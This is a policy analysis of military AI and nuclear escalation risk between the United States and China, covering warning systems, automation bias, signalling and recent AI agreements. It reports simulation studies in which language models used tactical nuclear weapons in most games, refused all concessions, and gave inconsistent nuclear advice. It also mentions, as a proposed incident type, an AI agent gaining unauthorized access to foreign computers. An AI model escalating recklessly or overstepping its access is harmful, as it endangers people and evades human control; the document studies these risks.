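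If China is expanding its nuclear arsenal to be sure it can retaliate, it should slow down once enough launchers can survive an attack, but it has less reason to do so if it wants political leverage. SIPRI's estimate of 20 new warheads in 2025 fits the retaliation explanation a little better, though one slow year could also reflect production problems.

Washington has done little to ease Chinese fears. Glaser and Fetter (2016) observed that the 2010 US Nuclear Posture Review took no clear position on whether to accept vulnerability to Chinese retaliation. A Chinese planner who prepares for the worst will assume that the United States does not accept it.

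The American warhead stockpile has not yet grown in response to China's build-up. SIPRI put it at 3,700 in both 2025 and 2026. The Biden administration signalled that it might load reserve warheads onto missiles to counter China and Russia, but did not do so. No treaty has prevented the United States from doing this since New START, its treaty with Russia, expired in February 2026. Golden Dome is more plausibly a reaction to China, although Russia and North Korea also have missiles that can reach the United States.

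### Launching on warning

A country that launches on warning fires its missiles after it detects an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. This makes silos useful even though the enemy knows where they are, because the warheads would hit empty silos. Kristensen and Korda report that the Pentagon believes China has at least three early-warning satellites. These can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground-based radars would probably confirm the warning.

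If the missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, Chinese leaders would have at most about 26 minutes to check the warning, decide, and get the order to the crews. They would have less time against a missile from a nearby submarine. The 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons does not give them more time.

Launch on warning addresses the threat from American missiles more directly than the threat from American AI, since any accurate missile can threaten a silo, with or without AI. Launch on warning also offers incomplete protection against conventional strikes and cyberattacks. Satellites that look for the heat of a large rocket may miss a low-flying cruise missile, and they can't detect malicious code in a command network.

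The posture creates a new danger that China could launch because of a false alarm. It would then be using nuclear weapons first without knowing it, though it reaffirmed in November 2025 that it would never do so. The posture would also require China to keep warheads on some missiles, after decades of storing them separately. Kristensen and colleagues think that corruption and the dismissal of senior officers may have made Chinese leaders less willing to do that in peacetime.

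Horowitz (2026) expects that countries less confident in their ability to retaliate will be more likely to adopt AI in ways that could speed up escalation. If that is right, American efforts to threaten China's arsenal could encourage Beijing to automate more of its warning and response.

### When one network serves nuclear and conventional forces

The United States might threaten China's nuclear weapons without intending to, because China's DF-26 missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. China also has a version for attacking ships. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists assumes that about a third of the 300 DF-26 launchers have a nuclear role.

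Early in a war over Taiwan, American commanders might attack these launchers to protect their aircraft carriers. Image-recognition software can distinguish a DF-26 from a fuel truck, but it can't identify which warhead is inside. If the commanders destroyed half of the launchers, they would on average destroy 50 of the 100 with a nuclear role. Chinese leaders watching these losses might conclude that Washington had begun to disarm them. Likewise, an American officer who sees a DF-26 heading for Guam can't tell whether its warhead is nuclear.

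Shared command networks could be more dangerous than shared missiles. A paper from ORF, an Indian think tank, gives the analyst David Logan's four conditions for nuclear and conventional forces to be entangled: they are in the same area, the same institutions and systems control them, their troops operate in similar ways, and they use similar delivery systems. Where the forces share institutions and control systems, an attack on a communications centre that directs conventional missiles could also cut off nuclear units, accidentally causing the linked failure in the earlier calculation.

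AI could make this accident more likely. Software that ranks targets by how much their loss would disrupt the enemy will tend to rank busy communications centres highly, and those may also carry nuclear orders. Programmers can mark some sites as off limits, as Maven does with its blue boxes, but they have to know which sites to mark, and China keeps that secret. The PLA would face a similar problem if it attacked American early-warning satellites, which watch for conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones.

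China could reduce the danger by separating its nuclear forces and networks from its conventional ones. But mixing them may discourage an enemy from attacking either, and separation would help the United States identify the nuclear launchers, which is one of the harder steps in a disarming strike.

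## AI advice and automated responses in a crisis

A government can escalate a crisis without deciding to, even if its software is very good. Its warning software may report an attack that isn't happening, or its officers may follow a bad recommendation. Its automated defences may react to those of the other side before anyone can step in, and its analysts' software may misclassify a conciliatory signal as a threat.

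### False alarms

Suppose a warning system detects 99 percent of real attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of assessments when there is no attack. Suppose also that an attack is under way in 1 of every 10,000 assessments. In a million assessments, the system would detect 99 of the 100 attacks and raise 9,999 false alarms in the other 999,900 assessments. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, or about 1 percent, would be correct.

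Attacks are so rare that an alarm is less than 99 percent likely to be right, even if the system detects 99 percent of attacks. An officer who knows the detection rate could easily mistake it for the chance that an alarm is right. The table shows the effect of changing one factor.

| Change | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| The system detects every attack | 1% |
| The false-alarm rate falls to 0.1% | 9% |
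| The false-alarm rate falls to 0.01% | 50% |
| A second, independent system must agree | 50% |
| An attack is under way in 1 of 100 assessments | 50% |

Better detection hardly helps, because the problem is false alarms. Reducing false alarms helps a great deal, but a system that needs more evidence before it raises an alarm will usually miss more attacks. A CSET brief on AI failures notes that attempts to make AI more robust often involve trade-offs of this kind.

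A second system helps only if it makes different mistakes. If it also raises a false alarm in half the cases where the first system does, only about 2 percent of the alarms that both raise are correct. Nobody has data from a real nuclear attack on a modern power, so developers would have to train AI systems on simulated attacks, and two systems trained on the same simulations could easily share mistakes.

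The last row describes a crisis, in which the system is the same but an attack is a hundred times more likely. The probability that an alarm is real rises to 50 percent, above the 33 percent threshold for striking first in the earlier example. But if the government has overestimated the danger, it will also overestimate the probability that the alarm is real, and will mistake its own fear for independent evidence. A country that launches on warning would have less than half an hour to notice the error.

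### Trusting software too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting good advice because it comes from software. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested for both in 236 US Army cadets at West Point and 702 young people with some university education from nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received an opinion, which was sometimes wrong, from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

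In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the right answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent, after adjusting for differences such as age and experience with AI. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when told that the adviser had been tested extensively. Being told this made almost no difference to how often the public changed their answers.

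Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. This figure probably overstates their distrust, since it seems to include people who kept their answer because the AI agreed with it. The number of trials in that analysis nearly equals the number of easier rounds with AI advice.

The cadets' results are encouraging, but the cadets made their own judgement before they saw the advice. A commander who receives a missile warning may have no other information about what is happening. People can also trust a good system too much, more so than a mediocre one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Commanders would therefore be most likely to believe a false alarm if the warning system had gone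 years without one.

This could be a particular problem in the PLA, where officers whose superiors doubt their judgement will find it hard to overrule a system those superiors bought. Probasco and colleagues warn that relying too much on such systems could increase the risk of miscalculation and escalation.

### Automated systems that react to each other

Suppose American and Chinese drones meet over the Taiwan Strait. Each side's software responds to jamming by jamming back 20 percent more strongly, and each response takes two seconds. After 30 seconds the jamming is 15 times as strong as at the start, and an officer may only just have read the first alert. If each response had been 20 percent weaker instead, the jamming would have faded to almost nothing in the same time.

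The rules that the software follows matter as much as its speed, which mainly determines whether a person can intervene if the rules are bad. Each military writes its rules in secret, and the two can't test their systems together before a crisis. Some writers fear that exchanges between these systems could end in a "flash war", a term that CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* discusses.

In a wargame described in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to show resolve. This is a worrying way to signal resolve, because a government would be giving up control just when it most needs it. The study was exploratory, so it shows how such escalation might happen but not how likely it is.

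### People and language models in the same crisis

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 48 teams, made up of 214 national security experts, advise an American president in a fictional crisis. An American carrier group faced Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait, and the teams first recommended how to use a new AI weapon. The president then used it regardless of their advice, and it misfired, causing Chinese casualties. The teams had to plan what to do next. Three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, played the same game by simulating whole teams.

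GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on nine. All three models chose more often than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often to use the AI weapon for automated targeting. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when its instructions included the president's priorities, even though one of those priorities was to avoid escalation. Simulated pacifists made much the same choices as simulated "aggressive sociopaths".

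Those models are now obsolete and their quirks are weak evidence about current ones, so the experts' behaviour is of more lasting interest. China's conduct affected the experts' choices, but information about the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. If real officials behave similarly, they may use a poorly tested weapon as readily as a well-tested one. With only 48 teams, though, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

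In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) tested which factors make a model more willing to go to war. He gave GPT-4o mini 640 versions of a decision about whether to intervene and ran each 100 times. On a scale of 0 to 100, strong domestic support raised the model's score for willingness to invade by about 26 points, and a high chance of victory raised it by about 23. Drawbacks such as heavy casualties mostly lowered it by 5 to 10 points each. This design isolates causes well, but the model makes only one decision and no opponent responds.

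### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played against each other as leaders of fictional nuclear superpowers, in 21 crises lasting 329 turns in total. On each turn, both models announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from it, without seeing the other's choice. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

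In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. The exception was a game in which GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Nuclear threats and strikes led the opponent to de-escalate only 25 percent of the time.

Deadlines seemed to make a large difference to escalation. On Payne's escalation scale, which runs up to 1,000, GPT-5.2's typical peak was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline. A model that looks restrained in one test may therefore be dangerous in a crisis with an ultimatum. But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

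All-out nuclear war happened three times in the simulations, and a model deliberately chose it only once. The other two wars came from a rule that occasionally replaced a model's action with a more extreme one. The opponent could see the action but could not tell it was an accident. The three wars are poor evidence that models tend to choose all-out war, but they show how an accident can be disastrous once both sides are near the top of the escalation scale.

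League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) reports quite different results from Payne's. In the first two setups, AI players in a border dispute between nuclear powers found ways to avoid war. In the third, one side was told to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson suspect that a game's objectives, rather than the models' tendencies, cause much of the escalation. However, they ran each setup only a few times, and their players could write their own moves, while Payne's had to choose from a list. Either difference might explain the contrast.

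In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test. They gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation, and varied the country and the wording. They ran each version five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time, but recommended threatening to use them 8 to 22 percent of the time.

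Part of the gap between 2 percent and Payne's 95 percent exists because each game involved many choices, about 31 between the two sides. If each choice had a 2 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47 percent of games would include at least one. The rest of the gap could come from the presence of an opponent, the scenarios or the pressure to win.

The benchmark's most useful result for a government may be how often the models changed their answers. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) had already found such inconsistency in older models, using a crisis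 over Taiwan.

A model's advice can also depend on the language it reasons in. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Payne's games and the benchmark were both in English, so their results may not apply when a PLA officer asks for advice in Chinese.

None of these experiments shows what a government would do. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to compare with the models', so they can't say whether officials would be more cautious. Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. A model's advice matters only if a leader follows it, and the best evidence on whether leaders would comes from an experiment in which cadets looked at pictures of aircraft. A more informative experiment would give experienced officials a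 current model as an adviser and compare their choices with those of officials without one.

### What Chinese military scholars fear

*Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (Bresnick, 2024) reviewed more than 50 Chinese articles on AI and future warfare, mostly by authors with ties to the PLA or the defence industry. Almost every article that discussed escalation argued that AI would make it harder to control. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology expected AI to increase the "uncertainty and uncontrollability" of crises. Others feared that autonomous systems could push the two sides towards "infinite escalation", that unexpected behaviour in nuclear command systems could start a nuclear war by accident, or that countries would deploy AI before testing it properly.

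These views conflict with much of the PLA's established thinking. Its theorists have written that China can control a conventional crisis and benefit from it, and official guidance from 2013 treats measured escalation as potentially useful. China has also refused to use crisis channels, for example when the American defence secretary called about a Chinese spy balloon in 2023. If the scholars are right about AI, this approach is riskier than Beijing has assumed.

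It's unclear how widely their concerns are shared or how much they influence policy. Bresnick cautioned that the articles are not authoritative guidance and saw no sign that Beijing would soon change its policy. The articles also appear to be the same 59 that Bresnick used to study obstacles to military AI, so they probably underrepresent optimists.

The worry has continued. The Jamestown Foundation reports that Zhang Gaosheng, of the China Institute of International Studies, wrote in April 2025 that putting AI into nuclear command and communications would raise the risk of nuclear escalation.

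### Signals that software misreads

Governments in a crisis communicate partly through their actions. Moving an aircraft carrier away from Taiwan might show that Washington wants to avoid a fight, but only if Beijing notices and understands the move. RAND expected machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis.

The PLA has asked companies for software that would use news, social media and business data to predict political tensions and unrest. At least one request was for help planning responses to "major international and domestic events". American decision-support projects tend to focus more on planning and managing forces, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*.

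Suppose Washington privately tells Beijing that it is withdrawing a carrier but keeps quiet in public to avoid looking weak, while American newspapers and retired admirals demand a tougher response. Software that reads only public sources would miss the reassurance and might predict an attack. If Washington made the reassurance public, the software would have to assess whether it was sincere, and a third country could try to obscure it with fake posts.

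Probasco and colleagues conclude that the United States may need new ways to send military and diplomatic signals if Beijing comes to depend on such tools. This is a sensible precaution, even though the PLA may never have adopted them. For now, American officials would do well to keep their private messages, public statements and military movements consistent, which would also help people interpret them.

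American software could also misread China. Chinese military scholars have written about using limited force to warn an opponent, and a system that sorts events into "attack" and "no attack" might label a warning shot as the start of a war. A language model could err in the other direction by giving an American analyst China's declared policy as a forecast of Beijing's behaviour. In a small follow-up test by Jensen and colleagues, a quarter of the answers given from China's position cited its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

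### How AI could calm a crisis

People misread events even without AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. They might have held fire if they had trusted the software more.

Better information could also reduce mistaken fear. In the earlier Taiwan example, each government crossed the threshold for striking first after finding an intruder in its satellite control system. Software that could show the intruder was only copying files might bring both back below that threshold.

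AI can also give leaders more time. If software does an hour's analysis in a minute, a commander can spend the other 59 minutes checking the result or calling the other side. But a military can instead use that time to attack sooner. In the war with Iran, American commanders got targeting information from Maven in minutes instead of hours or days, and they used it to attack faster. They had less reason for patience against Iran than they would against a nuclear power, so they might behave differently in a crisis with China.

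Another reason for calm comes from a RAND study of technology and deterrence, which found that individual technologies are seldom the main cause when deterrence fails. But it also found that the risk is greatest when several technologies together worsen older problems, as could easily happen in a crisis involving automated drones, cyber intrusions and AI warning systems all at once.

In the first example, the absence of an alarm is much more reliable than an alarm. The warning system's alarms are false 99 percent of the time, but when it raises no alarm, it has missed an attack in only about one of 990,000 assessments. Even in a crisis, when an attack is under way in 1 of 100 assessments, that rate rises to only about one in 10,000. A frightened government that sees no alarm therefore has a strong reason to wait, unless it suspects that an intruder has blinded the system.

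## Defensive fear, ambition, and whether restraint would be answered

Better software might correct a government's mistaken fears in a crisis, but it can't show whether a rival is arming out of fear or ambition. Policymakers need to know which, because reassurance can calm a frightened rival, while an ambitious one may take advantage of it.

### Jervis's two conditions

In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, even if neither wants to attack. The political scientist John Herz named the problem in 1950. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis found that its severity depends mainly on two conditions.

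Whether two rivals can both be safe depends partly on whether attack or defence has the advantage. Jervis suggested asking how much a state has to spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. If 50 cents is enough, two countries with equal budgets can both be safe. If it takes two dollars, each has to outspend the other to feel safe, and they can't both do that.

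The other condition is whether a state can tell its rival's offensive forces from defensive ones. Forts are useful mainly for defense, but a tank division can either repel an invasion or carry one out. Where the difference is visible, a country that only wants safety can build forts, and a rival that buys tanks shows that it wants more than safety. Jervis thought the worst situation was when attack has the advantage and the forces look alike, because a peaceful country then has to buy the same weapons as an aggressive one.

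An AI model that finds ships and vehicles in satellite images would help defend Taiwan, because an invasion fleet has to cross open water. It would also help an attacker hunt for China's mobile nuclear launchers. Outsiders could hardly tell which use its owner intended, because both rely on the same satellites and engineers can retrain a ship-finding model on pictures of trucks.

Drone swarms are somewhat easier to judge, because their range depends on physical things such as fuel and batteries. Taiwan's main island is about 130 kilometres from the mainland at the narrowest point. Drones with a range of 60 kilometres, launched from its beaches, could hit landing craft but not Chinese ports. They would also be cost-effective for the defender if they were much cheaper than the ships they destroyed. But the same drones could attack a port from the deck of a cargo ship. Even when a swarm's purpose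 is clear, it can be unclear whether that purpose is defensive. The PLA could call its anti-carrier swarms defensive because they would keep American ships away from China's coast, but it would also want to keep those ships away if it invaded Taiwan.

Cyber-defence tools are the hardest case because software that finds a weakness in a network so that the owner can repair it would find the same weakness for an intruder. The owner can search its own code first, but the intruder needs only one weakness that the owner has missed or not yet repaired. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Chinese models for AI-based attacks and argued that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. Bessent may have been sincere, but a Chinese official would see the United States keeping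 the best tools for breaking into Chinese networks.

Engineers might be able to make the difference between attack and defence more visible. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", the engineer Eric Drexler's idea for weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. But software would have to recognize an attack reliably, and both sides would have reasons to fool it. Patell and Guest think a geographical limit would be easier, because the weapon would only have to detect its own location. American drones might shut down if they crossed the middle of the Taiwan Strait, for example. Beijing would still have to confirm that nobody could remove the limit and that the United States had no large stock of drones without it.

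### Fear or ambition?

In Jervis's spiral model, states arm because they fear each other. He contrasted it with the deterrence model, in which at least one side wants to expand its power and sees concessions as weakness. A threat that would restrain an ambitious state may frighten a fearful one into arming faster.

*Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (Xiao, 2025) applies the fear-based account to AI. Xiao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, argues that neither government can be sure of the other's intentions and that no international authority can protect either of them. China's industrial plans alarmed Washington, which tightened export controls, and Beijing saw the controls as an attempt to contain it. Xiao proposes rebuilding basic trust, partly by agreeing on which areas are too sensitive for cooperation and not continually enlarging them. Among Americans, Scharre, Arbel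 and Tokson take a similar view.

Other Americans doubt that reassurance would help. The Los Angeles Times' *Trade deal or trade truce?* (2025) reports that some China specialists warn that Xi wants to displace the United States as the strongest economic and military power in Asia. Matthew Pottinger, Trump's leading China adviser in his first term, objected to chip sales, arguing that they risked trading a strategic technological advantage for money. If Xi does want to displace the United States, American restraint would mainly help him do it.

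This argument also has a Chinese version, with the roles reversed. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said before the September 2026 summit that Washington wanted talks on AI because it feared losing its lead. They expected Washington to tighten its controls on China anyway. By this reasoning, a Chinese concession would help the United States keep its lead without making China any safer.

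Qi (2026), who teaches international relations at Peking University, argues in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* that the rivalry is more dangerous than an ordinary security dilemma and that the two countries could "win the race but lose security". He agrees that each side fears falling behind and that each one's deployments push the other to spend more. But he sees a greater danger because both countries also want to use AI to change the situation in their own favour.

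In a pure security dilemma, the competition would end if both governments knew each other's intentions perfectly, because each would learn that the other only wanted to be safe. If Qi is right, each would instead learn that the other does want an advantage.

### What the stated aims show

Both governments say they want to lead. Bessent said "We must stay ahead", and Trump said "whoever wins SI wins", using "SI" ("super intelligence") in place of "AI". China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). China also aims to have a world-class military by mid-century, although it says it doesn't want an AI arms race.

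These statements fit Qi's argument but don't prove it. By Jervis's reasoning, a frightened state will also seek superiority if it thinks attack has the advantage, because equal strength would not make it safe. Officials may therefore give the same speech whether they want a lead for protection or for coercion.

The two governments' aims for Taiwan are more revealing than their aims for technology. At their meeting in Lima in November 2024, Biden told Xi that the United States opposed unilateral changes to the status quo by either side, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that Xi named Taiwan as one of four red lines for Washington. Beijing regards Taiwan as Chinese territory and wants eventually to govern it, so it wants to change the status quo. It also fears that American support could make Taiwan's separation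 permanent. Washington wants to preserve a military position in Asia that Beijing considers a threat. Each government is therefore defending something that the other would like to change.

The evidence therefore suggests that both governments act from a mixture of fear and ambition. Reassurance could reduce the part of the competition that comes from fear, but it would not settle the dispute over Taiwan or remove either government's wish to lead.

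### Could a small step reveal the answer?

A country could test its rival's response with a small act of restraint before attempting a large one. Suppose the country gains 10 from a large act if the rival answers with restraint and loses 30 if the rival exploits it. If the country thinks the two responses are equally likely, it should expect to lose 10 on average. It would have to be more than 75 percent confident that the rival would answer with restraint to justify the large act.

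Suppose the state first tries a step one-tenth as large, and takes the large one only if the rival reciprocates. It gains 1 and then 10 if the rival is fearful, but loses 3 and stops if the rival is ambitious. If the two are equally likely, the average gain is 4, so the small step is worth trying first.

But an ambitious rival might reciprocate the small step in order to exploit the large one. The first country would then lose 29, and the average result would be a loss of 9. To trust the response, the first country needs a reason to think an ambitious rival would have behaved differently.

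### Why a costly signal can persuade

Patell and Guest study this problem from the other side, asking how a powerful state could convince a rival that it will hold back. Their model concerns future AI that would let the United States dominate every other country, not the military AI of today. It has three steps:

1. The United States, which may be restrained or aggressive, sends a signal. The rival doesn't know which kind of government it faces.
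2. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war. War costs each side c.
3. If there is no war, the United States gains its decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. The rival loses V if it does, which is worse than war. An aggressive United States gains G by exploiting the advantage, while a restrained one gains nothing.

Suppose c is 30, V is 100 and G is 50, and the rival thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the United States is aggressive. The rival would lose 40 on average by waiting and 30 by going to war, so it attacks.

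A promise of restraint doesn't change this, because an aggressive government would make it too.

Spending money to show sincerity doesn't help either if the money is gone whatever happens next. A restrained government would pay up to 30 to avoid the war, while an aggressive one would pay up to 80 to avoid a loss of 30 and get the chance to gain 50. An aggressive government would therefore pay any amount that a restrained one would.

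A penalty for breaking the promise can work. The table shows what an aggressive government would get in each case.

| Signal | If it exploits its advantage | If it holds back | Does it hold back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise alone | 50 | 0 | No |
| Pays 20 whatever happens | 30 | −20 | No |
| Loses 20 if it breaks the promise | 30 | 0 | No |
| Loses 60 if it breaks the promise | −10 | 0 | Yes |

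The penalty has to be at least as large as the gain from breaking the promise. An aggressive government will then behave like a restrained one, which is enough for the rival to wait, even if it still doesn't know which kind of government it faces.

A penalty this large is difficult to find. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if they benefit from the breach. Patell and Guest suggest keeping AI chips in a foreign country that could seize them if the United States broke its word, while letting Americans use the chips remotely. But a state with overwhelming power might take the chips back by force, or be rich enough that losing them would matter little.

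A change of government could also bring in leaders whom the penalty would not restrain. The rival should wait only if the chance of that is no more than c divided by V, or 30 percent in this example. A signal therefore doesn't have to be perfect. A rival that starts at 40 percent needs only enough reassurance to lower its estimate to 30 percent.

### Promises about software that nobody can see

In the model, a rival would almost certainly notice a broken promise, because the rival would lose its independence. But a government could secretly break a promise about present-day military software. The more likely its rival is to find out, the smaller the penalty needed to deter cheating. Suppose the government gains 10 by letting drones choose targets without human approval, after promising not to. If its rival has a 10 percent chance of finding out, the penalty has to be at least 100 to make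 cheating unattractive. If the chance is 50 percent, a penalty of 20 is enough.

Nuclear inspectors could check compliance by physical measurement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked identical from outside. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20, so inspectors used equipment that detected neutrons from the warheads to tell the missiles apart. No comparable instrument can establish what an AI system would do in a war. Researchers can examine a model's inner workings, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

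Even a perfect inspection would cover only the system the inspectors saw. Patell and Guest point out that a rival would also need to know that no other powerful system existed, which might require tracking computing power across the whole country. A military could also change the software after the inspectors left.

Some American restraint is already written policy. Qi cites a Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and a senior review of certain autonomous weapons. China has published a position paper urging all countries to use military AI prudently. A foreign government can't use either document to check what happens inside a command post. Restraint would be more convincing if it involved things a rival could observe, such as where drone ships patrol or whether uncrewed aircraft fly near the rival's coast.

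### From Lima to Shenzhen

The delegations to the first US-China talks devoted to AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, were poorly matched. The United States sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The White House included both points in its written readout, and, according to Dawn, an official Chinese summary echoed the American account. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the two countries had never made the nuclear statement before (the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

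Under the signalling model, the nuclear statement is weak evidence of restraint. Neither government was known to want a machine to decide on nuclear war, so they gave up little by making the promise. The statement also doesn't cover software that warns of an attack, tracks launchers or advises the leader who makes the decision. But it gives each government a public standard it can accuse the other of violating.

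The two governments agreed on more practical steps during Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. Their closely matching written statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), announce a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due by or in November, and a "communication channel" for AI incidents. The White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but the Chinese statement still called it "AI".

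The dialogue is part of the two countries' trade talks. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead those talks, set it up and had already held one session, China's commerce ministry said, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The dialogue therefore has senior leadership, but a tariff dispute could interrupt it, and it is not a direct line between military commanders. Trump had modest ambitions for the summit. *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that he wrote beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

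Bessent described a broader agenda in a November speech, saying he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The September statements contain no such commitment.

Accounts of the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on November 19 differ more. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). No written statement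 released after the talks contains the agreement Bessent described.

Bessent's words leave the rule's scope unclear. A rule about any military decision could forbid a ship's software from shooting down a missile or jamming a drone unless a person approved. A rule about major military actions might allow both, even though such exchanges could start the escalation the rule is supposed to prevent. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments haven't yet decided which actions are major or how much human involvement is enough. They also haven't explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

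### What can change without verification

A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a notification or a hotline, that reduces uncertainty without limiting forces. Lonergan puts the September agreement in this category. It doesn't restrain either country's AI or change the balance between them, and it has no means of verification or enforcement.

The incident channel could still affect how a government interprets an accident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, proposed that it cover cases in which an AI agent gains unauthorized access to computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected it to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo added that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, since it can't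 warn the other about incidents it doesn't know about.

Qi would limit the channel to establishing whether an incident is real or faked and whether it is spreading. Before discussing blame, officials would quickly exchange a few facts, including when the incident happened, which sector it affected, who might be responsible and what they had done to contain it.

In the earlier Taiwan example, each government had found an intruder in its satellite control system and put the chance of an attack at 35 percent, just above its 33 percent threshold for striking first. An explanation with details that its engineers could check might change that decision. If a government with no plan to attack could supply such details 90 percent of the time, and one preparing an attack could fake them only 60 percent of the time, receiving them would lower the estimate to 26 percent. If both governments received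 such an explanation, both would wait. If an attacker could fake the details 90 percent of the time too, the estimate would stay at 35 percent.

The channel is therefore likely to help more with accidents than with deliberate attacks. After an accident, both governments want the truth to be known, and even an ambitious government has no reason to want a war it didn't plan. A government preparing a surprise attack would use the channel to lie. Secrecy is another obstacle, because useful details may reveal how a network works or how the defenders detected the intruder. The channel also works only if the other side answers, and China has sometimes refused to answer during crises.

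### Has either side changed a programme?

There is no public evidence that either country has changed a military AI programme because of the 2024 statement or the 2026 talks. Hegseth ordered an "AI-first" force fourteen months after Biden and Xi called for prudence. A new administration had taken office in between, an example of the problem of changing governments that Patell and Guest describe. On September 30, five days after Xi's visit ended, Hegseth announced the plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Xi was still calling for an "intelligent military system" in July 2026. The PLA could have cancelled a project in secret, but that would not reassure Washington.

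This doesn't show that restraint fails, because neither agreement required anyone to give up a programme. Bessent said the understanding on human involvement would not affect the competition, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua, has published a warning that rivalry could overshadow the dialogue unless both governments match their policies to their stated aims.

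American chip policy has come closer to testing whether restraint would be answered. Washington relaxed its controls in August 2025 and again in December with the H200 licences. Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to develop their own chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again, including on chips that Chinese customers can rent in overseas data centres.

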